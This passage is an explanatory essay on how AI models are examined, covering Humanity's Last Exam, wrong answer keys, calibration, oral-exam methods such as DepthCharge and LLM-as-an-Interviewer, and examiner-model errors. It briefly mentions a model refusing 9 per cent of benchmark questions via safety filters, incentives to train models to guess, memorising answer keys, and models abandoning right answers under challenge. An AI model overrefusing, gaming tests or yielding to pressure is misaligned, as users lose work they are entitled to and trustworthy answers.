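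This is a ceiling effect, and mistakes in the answer key make it worse. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found that the key was wrong in 63 of the 69 disputed questions they examined. Those 63 are about one in 86 of the whole set, which hardly matters when a model gets half the questions wrong. But if a model misses only 8 per cent, wrong keys could account for a seventh of its apparent mistakes. Two models that differ by one point may differ only in how often they happen to agree with a wrong key.

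Researchers tried to keep the test useful by revising it. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), MMLU-Redux contains 3,000 questions checked by hand, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options per question, which cuts the score from guessing to 10 per cent. The best models now have little room left to improve on MMLU-Pro or on the science test GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, removed from its main index in September for that reason.

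### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025 to replace these tests. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented it as the "final" closed-ended academic benchmark. The version published in Nature a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), dropped the word "final" and mostly called the exam HLE.

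HLE has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. Mathematics makes up 41 per cent, biology and medicine 11 per cent, and humanities and social science 9 per cent. Prizes totalling $500,000 and co-authorship of the paper helped attract nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. Test-takers must, for example, work out how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and list every closed syllable in a verse of the Hebrew Bible according to recent research on medieval pronunciation.

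Each question has one short answer that software can check. About a quarter are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer. Around 14 per cent include an image. The rules exclude open-ended questions, matters of interpretation and anything a quick web search would answer.

For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers gave each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before human review, plus two more OpenAI models if it had no image. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject then suggested improvements, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. They kept some questions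 private to check whether developers had fitted their models to the public ones.

### What the filter does to the scores

In the Nature paper's results, GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6 and o1 8.0. These four models had been used to filter the questions, and removing the questions a model answered correctly leaves it with a score near zero on the rest. The scores are above zero largely because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

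The filter also makes the first gains hard to interpret. Suppose two equally good models can each answer 30 of 100 submitted questions, with 20 in common. If the organisers remove every question the first model can answer, 70 remain. The first model then scores 0 per cent, while the second answers 10 of the 70 and scores 14 per cent. The difference would look like progress even though the models are equally good. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI warn that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

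But this explanation does not go very far. No model released after mid-2025 took part in the filtering, so differences among those models must have other causes. These could include better knowledge and reasoning, but also exposure to the questions, which have been public since the exam's release. (Tests with unseen questions are the way to check for that.)

### Scores with and without tools

Without tools, a model has to answer from what it learned in training and what it can work out. With tools, it can search the web and run code, so the exam also tests whether it can find the answer. The early 2026 scores below cover only the questions without images.

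| When | Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7 | – |
| 2025 | o1 | 8.0 | – |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | – |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3 | – |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | – |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | – |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53 | – |

The first four scores come from the Nature paper. The two from early 2026 come from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and are averages over five attempts at each question.

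The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Anthropic's own results for Mythos Preview. Search added about eight points. To stop the model from looking up the answers, Anthropic blocked known websites that discuss the exam, had another Claude model read every transcript for signs of copying, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. This should catch most direct copying, although the blocklist would miss any site that nobody had found.

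Fable 5's 53 per cent comes from Artificial Analysis, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that the model refused 9 per cent of the questions. Its safety filters block many questions about biology and chemistry. Artificial Analysis let Anthropic's system pass flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the score probably includes answers from both models. If the refused questions had all counted as wrong, 53 per cent would mean that Fable 5 got 58 per cent of the rest right. The gap in the table between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 is too small to show that Mythos Preview knew more when the test conditions differ this much.

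Even the layout of the answer can affect the score. HLE's standard prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence figure. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* instead had its model put the final answer in a box, as the model had learned to do in mathematics training, and accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points. Accuracy also generally rises with the length of the reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens (pieces of text), then falls. Models probably write most on the questions they find hardest, so the fall does not prove that longer reasoning does harm.

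Scores by subject also need caution. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested 29 models on the exam's multiple-choice questions without images. They found little sign that the eight subject categories measure separate abilities, and concluded that these questions may not distinguish well between the strongest models.

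Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists HLE as a legacy test, although it was supposed to outlast its predecessors. The firm's index now uses HLE-Diamond instead, a set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, which models answer without tools.

### Wrong answer keys

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, checked HLE's biology and chemistry questions against published research. About 29 per cent had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers had not required them to check the full solution.

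The filter raises the share of questions with such errors. A model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong, so nearly every question with a wrong key gets through. If 5 per cent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of them passed, those 3,500 questions would make up 27 per cent of the 13,000 that reached reviewers. The true error rate among submissions is unknown.

The organisers had run two audits before the release. They had students at leading US universities solve samples of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and estimated that experts would dispute 15.4 per cent of the public set. In a review of biology, chemistry and health questions after FutureHouse's criticism, the estimate for those subjects was about 18 per cent, or 25 per cent if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The organisers argue that a single reviewer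 often misses something, such as a decades-old paper that settles the answer, and that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience. These points are reasonable, but they mean that outsiders cannot check some of the answers. After the release, the organisers paid for error reports and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting.

Zhai and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the explanation that comes with an answer, which doesn't affect the marks, so the three-quarters of questions that were repaired or uncertain did not all have wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on questions whose wording or answer changed, but only 10 points on the whole exam, which implies that such changes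 affected about a quarter of the questions.

One revised question was about a method in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to say how often the larger model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was less than always, because hardware rounding produces tiny differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, but a test graded against a fixed key doesn't allow for that.

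Corrections raised the scores of the seven models in the main results by roughly 8 to 12 points but left their order unchanged. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4 to 48.2 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9 to 36.4. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because models helped to find errors and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. Models also did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole, which would be expected if some fairly easy questions had survived the filter only because their keys were wrong.

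Errors on this scale also limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If 15 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect expert would score about 85 per cent, and a model that scored much higher would probably have memorised the key.

### Guessing and abstaining

HLE's main score counts right answers and treats a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so guessing cannot lower a model's score. Suppose models A and B each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. A gets the other 50 wrong, while B gets 10 wrong and says "I don't know" to the other 40. Both score 50 per cent, but a user who cannot check the answers is much better off with B. If B guessed on those 40 questions and each had five options, it would gain about eight points but become less useful to that user.

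An examiner can change this by subtracting k points for each wrong answer. A candidate who is right with probability c then expects to gain c − k(1 − c) from answering, so answering pays only if

c > k ÷ (1 + k)

Guessing raises a candidate's expected score when wrong answers carry no penalty. If each wrong answer loses one point, a candidate should answer only when more than 50 per cent sure. With this penalty, A scores 0 and B scores 40.

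Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 scores higher on accuracy alone, but slightly lower when wrong answers count against it, though that last difference is within the margin of error.

### Calibration on HLE

HLE also asks models to state how confident they are in each answer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says that it is 70 per cent sure. The organisers group answers by stated confidence and calculate

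calibration error = √(weighted average of (confidence − accuracy)²)

with larger groups counting for more. GPT-4o had an error of 89 points at 2.7 per cent accuracy, so it typically claimed to be about 90 per cent sure of answers that were almost always wrong. The error was 83 for o1 and 50 for GPT-5. Among the early 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 40 and GPT-5.2 one of 45.

The filter made the earliest calibration errors larger than they should be. A model that gives 90 per cent confidence for each of 100 answers and gets 90 right is perfectly calibrated. If the organisers then keep only the ten questions it got wrong and ask them again, it will probably still give 90 per cent confidence and get almost none right, for a calibration error close to 90 percentage points. The figures for GPT-4o and o1 therefore show that these models made confident mistakes, but not how often they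 did so on ordinary questions.

Wrong answer keys also add to the calibration error, because they mark a model wrong when it confidently gives the right answer. After Zhai and colleagues' corrections, the error fell from 40 to 32 for Opus 4.6 and from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2. These models were not used to filter the questions, so their overconfidence is harder to attribute to the filtering. A model that always claimed to be 80 per cent sure and was right 48 per cent of the time would have an error of 32.

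### How often models guess on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly with AA-Omniscience, a private test of 3,000 factual questions that models answer without tools. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly out of all those it does not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

In the example above, the rate is 100 per cent for model A and 20 per cent for model B. Rates also differ widely among the leading models of late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026). In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) gave 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent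 for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model can have a higher rate than another and still give fewer wrong answers. A model with 60 per cent accuracy and a rate of 59 per cent answers about 24 questions in 100 wrongly, whereas one with 40 per cent accuracy and a rate of 50 per cent gets 30 wrong. A model could also reach a rate of zero by refusing to answer anything. The rate is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, and Artificial Analysis now counts the two separately in its index and gives accuracy twice the weight. Under those weights, model B would gain from a guess only if it was at least 56 per cent sure.

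The large differences between leading models also suggest that guessing depends partly on how developers train their models, not only on the models' knowledge. A company that wants a high HLE score has a reason to train its model to answer every question.

### What closed questions leave out

"Humanity's Last Exam" states that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". No single person is an expert in hummingbird anatomy, Hebrew phonology and abstract algebra, and the organisers give no human score for the whole exam. "Expert-level" here would mean matching many specialists, each on a few questions in their own field.

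The person who contributes a question also does part of the work for the model by choosing the problem, making sure it has an answer and putting it in a form that a program can mark. A researcher has to decide which problem is worth months of effort, often without knowing whether it can be solved.

The model also never has to defend its answer. The HLE marker, itself a language model, compares the final answer with the key and ignores the reasoning, so a right answer earns full marks even if the argument for it is wrong. The organisers knew this and encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. That makes lucky answers rarer, but an examiner who could ask the model to explain its answer would find out more.

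Finally, each question is a single short task. When Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, it added AA-Briefcase, which gives models projects that would take people weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. An early mistake there can spoil all the later work, whereas a wrong answer on HLE affects only one of 2,500 questions. High scores on hard questions also do not guarantee success on easy ones or on paid work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests easy questions separately, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

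## Oral examinations with follow-up questions

An oral examiner can ask a candidate to defend an answer, unlike the marker of Humanity's Last Exam. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought this kind of questioning would work on machines too. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he proposed judging a machine by whether its typed conversation could pass for a person's. He said examiners already used a version of this test, called a viva voce, to find out whether a candidate really understood something or had "learnt it parrot fashion".

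The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. In reply, Turing imagined an oral exam for a machine that had written one. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep answering this well "an easy contrivance". He thought the phrase better fitted something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet.

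### Could a machine pass from memory?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass an hour-long typed examination using only stored conversations. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. When the examiner types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the examiner's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three, and so on. Every reply makes sense because a programmer thought of it in advance. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

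Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This is his reply to the objection that the machine's list would be too long, and he calculates the length himself. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, whereas physicists put the number of particles in the observable universe at around 10^80.

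In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses physics to answer Block. He calculates the limits that space and time place on storing and transmitting information. Because of these limits, he writes in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a memorising machine could pass only a test lasting a few seconds at most.

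Block and Shieber can both be right. Sensible replies do not logically guarantee intelligence, but no machine that anyone could build would get through a long, open conversation by looking up whole conversations. Shieber's point matters more for someone examining a real language model. It does not completely remove the problem, because Block also suggested a hybrid machine with a fairly small store of conversations and a set of tricks, which might do as well as most people.

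An exam on one topic is also much easier to prepare for than an hour of open conversation. If an examiner has ten plausible follow-ups to every answer, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five follow-ups. A model is unlikely to have seen them all in training, but it doesn't need to if it can answer each question without relying on the earlier ones, as it can when every question asks for a separate fact. The most informative follow-ups are those the candidate can answer only by using what it has already said, like the examiner's question about Christmas.

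### Fortnow's oral exam for GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert on any topic. In Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed that "PhD-level" could mean being able to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in one's field. Many PhD programmes test this with an oral exam on a list of papers the student has read, so Fortnow gave GPT-5 such an exam.

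He chose two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. One paper shows that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it is not. Both can be true because the first is about listing the points in order of distance, while the second finds the distances without ordering the points. They suit an oral exam because a candidate who has learned only the papers' conclusions cannot explain how they are compatible. One reader commented that the newer paper cites the older one, which would have made the explanation easier to find.

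Fortnow found the answers a little more technical than he would have liked, but thought GPT-5 would probably have passed. He wrote that a good student might work harder to understand a paper intuitively and later extend it. He also wrote that models had mostly not done significant original research, but later results have made that remark outdated.

This is one expert's opinion of one conversation. Fortnow published no marking scheme or score, nobody marked the answers a second time, and no student took the same exam. Another reader raised the more general objection that oral exams work because "humans can't remember lots of stuff without understanding it". A model can store far more text than a person, so fluent recall is weaker evidence of understanding in a model.

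### The endodontics board exam

Dental Tribune describes a more formal exam run by Poorya Jalali of Texas A&M University and his colleagues. The American Board of Endodontics certifies specialists in root canal treatment, and its oral exam tests whether candidates can justify their clinical decisions from the research literature. Two certified endodontists wrote three cases with 20 open questions each and gave them to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same two examiners marked every answer from 0 to 3. Gemini averaged 2.83 and GPT-4o averaged 2.73. The difference was not significant, although GPT-4o's results varied more between cases.

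These scores are close to the maximum of 3. If the examiners gave only whole marks, at least 83 per cent of Gemini's marks and 73 per cent of GPT-4o's must have been 3s, so the exam could do little to distinguish the two models or show how much better a specialist would do. Jalali judges the models comparable to advanced trainees, but Dental Tribune mentions no trainees who took the exam.

Three cases are also a small sample. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a review of oral exams for human candidates in medicine, found that a reliability of 0.80 requires six to ten cases or examiners. By the standard formula for shortening a test, three cases would give a reliability of only about 0.55 to 0.67, assuming that models' performance varies between cases as much as people's does. Dental Tribune does not report how often the two examiners agreed. The examiners also wrote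 the cases themselves, so their marks are not fully independent of the questions.

SaudiDent's *Board-Level Intelligence* (2026) reported in its headline that the chatbots had passed the simulated exam, but Jalali warns that they would not necessarily pass the real one, in which candidates face live examiners, work against the clock and interpret X-rays themselves. The models he tested answered written questions and got descriptions of the X-rays. They also received each patient's details at the start, whereas in VivaBench and in Microsoft's study of its MAI-DxO system the candidate has to ask for them. The results are evidence that the models could justify decisions on these three cases. But there was no live examiner to pursue weak answers, which is the part of an oral exam that Turing cared about, so Jalali's exam resembles a good written exam with open questions.

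### How DepthCharge works

Live experts are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the follow-ups. Sheppert (2026), in *DepthCharge*, describes a program that questions a model about any subject with publicly checkable facts. An examiner model writes the questions and marks the answers. The exam on a topic such as influenza goes like this:

1. The program splits the topic into branches, such as causes, symptoms and types.
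2. For each branch it looks up a fact that it can verify, at first in Wikipedia.
3. The examiner model turns the fact into a question and puts it to the candidate.
4. The examiner model checks whether the answer contains the fact. A wrong answer ends that line of questioning.
5. From a right answer, the examiner model extracts a concept that the candidate mentioned. If the candidate mentioned influenza viruses, the next question might be which mutations let the virus resist the drug oseltamivir.
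6. The program looks up a fact about that concept and repeats the process one level deeper.

The questions are designed to get harder with depth. Depths 1 to 3 use Wikipedia summaries, depths 4 to 6 use the detailed parts of articles, and depths 7 to 9 use professional sources such as clinical guidelines. Depths 10 to 12 use specialist research, and depths 13 and beyond use publications from the past two years.

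Wrong answers end lines of questioning, so fewer lines remain at greater depths, where a single lucky answer could look like 100 per cent accuracy. DepthCharge therefore asks 30 questions at every depth, divided among the surviving lines. Ten lines get three questions each, and a single line gets all 30. The estimate is still rough, since 15 right answers out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy from 33 to 67 per cent.

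### Expected Valid Depth

The program then combines the accuracy at each depth into one score:

survival at depth d = accuracy at depth 1 × accuracy at depth 2 × … × accuracy at depth d

Expected Valid Depth (EVD) = sum of the survival at all depths

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly at depth 1, and 50 per cent at depths 2 and 3. Its survival is 0.80, then 0.40, then 0.20, so its EVD is 1.40. This is roughly how many increasingly specialised questions a user could expect to ask before getting a wrong answer. The exam stops once survival falls below 0.20.

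Sheppert tested five commercial models, which he calls A to E without naming them, on four subjects:

| Model | Medicine | Constitutional law | Ancient Rome | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.55 | 6.49 | 4.96 | 5.33 |
| B | 5.41 | 4.16 | 5.36 | 5.06 |
| C | 5.17 | 5.22 | 4.79 | 6.06 |
| D | 4.85 | 6.94 | 5.24 | 6.21 |
| E | 3.52 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 3.45 |

Model A comes first in medicine, second in law, and third in quantum computing and Ancient Rome. Model D comes first in law and quantum computing but fourth in medicine, and Model B comes first only in Ancient Rome. Sheppert concludes that a hospital or law firm should test models on its own subject.

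That advice is sensible, but some of the changes in ranking could be due to chance. Sheppert estimates a standard error of 0.3 for A's score in medicine. If the other scores are about as uncertain, two of them have to differ by roughly 0.8 before the gap is convincing. The top four models on Ancient Rome are all within 0.6 of each other, so B's first place there means little. But A leads D by 2.7 in medicine, and that lead disappears in every other subject. This is good evidence that the gap between two models depends on the subject, even where it is unclear which of them is ahead.

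Sheppert also argues that EVD reveals differences that ordinary accuracy hides, because EVD ranges from 3.45 to 7.55 while overall accuracy ranges only from 73 to 87 per cent. But the accuracy figures already show a twofold difference, since a model with 73 per cent accuracy makes about twice as many mistakes as one with 87 per cent. Multiplying accuracies makes that difference easier to see. EVD does correct for the fact that a model whose exam ends early has faced mostly easy questions. For example, D's 82 per cent accuracy over eleven depths in law is a better performance than A's 85 per cent over seven depths on Ancient Rome.

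The meaning of an EVD of 7.55 depends on Sheppert's settings. He normally uses three depths for each level of difficulty. A's score in medicine was 2.51 with one depth per level and 12.18 with five. Scores are comparable only if the exams used the same settings and the same examiner model.

Accuracy fell with difficulty, from 92–100 per cent at the Wikipedia-summary level to 52–84 per cent at the textbook level and 17–77 per cent at the professional level. A model that sounds expert at the start of a conversation, for example about medicine or law, may therefore be wrong on most of the harder questions that follow.

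The result is weaker evidence of understanding, because every DepthCharge question asks for a fact. A model that had memorised enough medical literature would do very well even if it understood none of it. Sheppert considers this a strength, since a doctor would want a model that has learned the literature thoroughly. The model also influences its own exam. The examiner only follows up on concepts the model mentions, so a model that sticks to safe ones will get easier questions. Sheppert welcomes this too, as a sign that the model stays within what it knows. Both replies make sense for choosing a reference tool, but they don't make the exam a test of understanding.

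### LLM-as-an-Interviewer

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o as an examiner that also asks for reasons. Its interviews had three parts.

First, the examiner changed questions from existing tests so that a memorised answer would not work. In mathematics it usually replaced a number with a letter, so that a cake that needs 1.5 cups of flour became one that needs y cups. Second, if the candidate got the answer wrong, the examiner pointed out the mistake without giving the solution and let the candidate try again. Third, the examiner asked a follow-up question. It might ask how the candidate had worked out a particular quantity, or ask for a fact missing from the first answer.

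The table gives the percentage of right answers on 500 mathematics questions for four of the six models:

| Model | Original question | Changed question | After one hint | After two hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 44.4 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 45.4 | 30.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8 | 25.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 34.6 |

All four models did worse on the changed questions. Memorisation is one possible reason. Two others are that a question with a letter in it requires a formula as its answer, which may be harder, and that the examiner also marked the working. GPT-3.5 reached the right result by faulty working on 3 per cent of the questions. The hints changed the ranking. Qwen2.5-Math, a small model specialised in mathematics, was ahead of Llama before any hints, as it would have been in a written exam, but was seven points behind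 after two.

To check the effect of memorisation, Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr, on the mathematics test. After this training, the models averaged 69 and 42 per cent on the original questions, but only 12 and 11 per cent on the changed ones. Without it, they scored 8 per cent on the originals and 5 and 2 per cent on the changed questions. Changing the questions therefore removed most but not all of the advantage gained from training on the test.

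The follow-ups come closest to Turing's purpose. In the mathematics test, the six models correctly answered between 82 and 99 per cent of the follow-ups to problems they had solved, so they could usually explain their solutions. The spread was much wider on a second set of reasoning problems. After solving a problem, GPT-4o answered 96 per cent of the follow-ups correctly, but DeepSeek-Math, another small specialised model, answered only 42 per cent.

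The models did worse on follow-up questions after wrong answers. In mathematics, GPT-4o scored 17 per cent on these and 99 per cent on follow-ups after right answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the examiner mostly asked for reasons after a right answer and for clarification after a wrong one. GPT-4o also marked its own answers. All the models tested are now old, so the percentages do not describe current models, but the method would work on any model.

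### A short examination

Suppose an examiner asks a model what happens to the water level in a full glass when a floating ice cube melts. The model correctly says that the level stays the same. The examiner asks why, and the model correctly explains that floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that much water. For the second follow-up, the examiner says the glass now contains sea water. The model answers that the level still stays the same, because floating ice always displaces its own weight.

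The reason is true, but the conclusion is false. Sea water weighs about 1.025 grams per millilitre, so 100 grams of ice displaces only 97.6 millilitres of it. The ice melts into 100 millilitres of fresh water, so the level rises slightly.

The model would have received full marks on a written exam containing only the first question, or from an oral examiner who stopped after asking for the reason. The second follow-up shows that the model could state the principle but, on this occasion, did not apply it to a new case. Its first two answers are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than they seemed.

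The mistake does not show that the model was repeating a memorised answer. Many people who understand why things float would overlook the salt. The mistake could also be bad luck, because a candidate who answers 90 per cent of such questions correctly will get at least one of three wrong 27 per cent of the time. Or the earlier conversation could have caused it, if the model carried its first answer over to the new question.

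The examiner can separate these explanations with more questions. If the model gets the sea-water question right in nine out of ten new conversations, the earlier exchange probably caused the error. If it fails there too, the examiner can ask how many millilitres the ice displaces. A model that now corrects itself knows the principle but needs a prompt to apply it, and under Zanger's scheme for physics students it would lose a point for the hint. If the model still gets it wrong, the examiner could try a cube with a steel ball frozen inside it. The water level falls when that cube melts, because the ball displaces less water lying on the bottom than when the ice held it up. Failing all of these questions would be fairly strong evidence that the model had only learned the standard puzzle.

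### Examiner models that mark wrongly

All of this assumes the examiner marks correctly. LLM-as-an-Interviewer reports that four of its researchers checked GPT-4o's work as an examiner and judged about 90 per cent of it correct. GPT-4o sometimes criticised correct parts of an answer or treated the reference solution as the only acceptable one. Some of its follow-up questions concerned points the candidate had not raised.

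A 10 per cent marking error rate matters more in an exam that multiplies its scores across depths. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly at every depth and the marker misjudges 10 per cent of both right and wrong answers. The model's measured accuracy at each depth is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 per cent. Its survival after seven depths should be 0.95⁷ ≈ 70 per cent, but the measured figure is 0.86⁷ ≈ 35 per cent.

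However, errors may cluster. Kim and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4o interviews without an error fell by only 4 percentage points by the third turn, whereas independent errors would have lowered it by about 18. Most interviews therefore had no errors, while a few had several, so one bad interview should carry little weight.

DepthCharge gives its marker an easier job, because the program has already looked up the fact and the marker only checks whether the answer contains it. Even so, when Sheppert had three models from different families mark the same 100 answers, all three agreed on only 77. He found that each marker ranked the candidates in the same order, but the sample had only about five answers from each of 20 exams, which is too few to be sure of the ranking.

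Markers can also favour a style. When GPT-4o marked single answers to science questions, longer answers tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlation weakened as the interview went on, perhaps because the hints let models add what their short answers had left out.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos dealt with this problem in their exams for New York University students by using three graders: Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. In their second group, of 37 students, the graders gave identical marks 49 per cent of the time at first and 86 per cent after reading each other's reasons. Gemini still gave higher marks than Claude, by 1.08 points out of 20 in the first group and 0.38 in the second. Ipeirotis and Rizakos kept it because a generous grader forces the strict ones to justify their deductions. Each grader had to score five separate qualities and quote the transcript in support. A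 person reviewed the exam if Claude and GPT-5 differed by more than one point, or if Gemini was more than two points from the midpoint between them, which happened once in the second group.

Agreement between markers does not prove that they are right. The course instructor also graded the first group, and his marks were closest to Gemini's generous ones. After reading the evidence that the stricter models had quoted, he accepted most of their deductions. The models may have marked more accurately, or he may have been swayed by the list of quotations. Only experts who mark without seeing the models' scores could show which explanation is right, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos leave that for future work. In *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, agreement beyond chance between human examiners rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after they had received training or a standard procedure.

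Examiner models also make mistakes when asking questions. In the first group of New York exams, 31 per cent of the examiner's question turns contained two or more questions. Instructions in the prompt did not stop this, but a program that detected such turns and requested a single question reduced the share to 11 per cent. The examiner also tended to rephrase a question when a student wanted to hear it again, which sometimes changed its meaning. A model taking the exam can reread a double question more easily than a nervous student can remember one, but it may still lose marks if it answers only half.

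### Different questions for different candidates

If one candidate mentions a famous drug and another mentions an obscure protein, they will get different follow-ups, and the second candidate may have the harder exam. DepthCharge limits the difference by taking all questions at a given depth from the same kind of source. This only partly solves the problem, because two facts from professional guidelines can still differ a lot in difficulty.

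An examiner model told to choose cases at random can choose some far more often than others. Ipeirotis and Rizakos gave an examiner model eight case studies and told it to pick one at random for each exam. It picked a case about the property company Zillow in six of the first seven exams. After they removed that case, it picked one about predictive policing in 14 of 22 exams. For the second group, ordinary code drew the case, and all eight came up, none in more than 22 per cent of the exams.

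The simplest remedy is to give every candidate the same opening questions and vary only the follow-ups. Kim and colleagues did this with their changed questions, using the opening questions to compare models and the follow-ups mainly to find out why a particular model succeeds or fails. An examiner could also put each candidate's follow-ups to the others. This would show whether one candidate had an easier set, though some questions would no longer fit the conversation.

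### Dropping a right answer under challenge

Human examiners sometimes challenge a right answer to see whether the candidate will defend it. A model may give in, as a large model did in Abdelkarim's experiment when a small one criticised its answers.

Most of the evidence from LLM-as-an-Interviewer cannot reveal whether a model changes its mind whenever anyone objects. The examiner was supposed to give hints only after a wrong answer, so a model with this weakness would gain from the hints and hardly ever lose. GPT-4o's rise from 44.4 to 63.6 per cent shows that it could use correct criticism, but not whether it could resist bad criticism.

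In a fair test, the examiner challenges every answer in the same neutral words, whether right or wrong, and counts the changes in both directions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After the challenge, it abandons 12 right answers and corrects 8 wrong ones, so its score drops to 76. It has changed 15 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, which suggests that it can partly tell which answers are weak. If it changed 40 per cent of both, its score would drop to 56. Its changes would then depend only on the objection, and its first answers would be the better measure of its knowledge.

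The New York graders suggest how far recent models move when others disagree with them. In the first group, after each model read the other two graders' reasons, Gemini lowered its average by 1.3 points out of 20, Claude raised its average by 0.9 and GPT-5 raised its average by 0.3. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think evidence persuaded the graders, because the graders cited passages from the transcripts when they changed a score. But a model that was only conforming could also find a quotation to justify the change. An examiner could test for this by sometimes supplying a bad argument and seeing whether the model still changes its position.

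### Losses in long conversations

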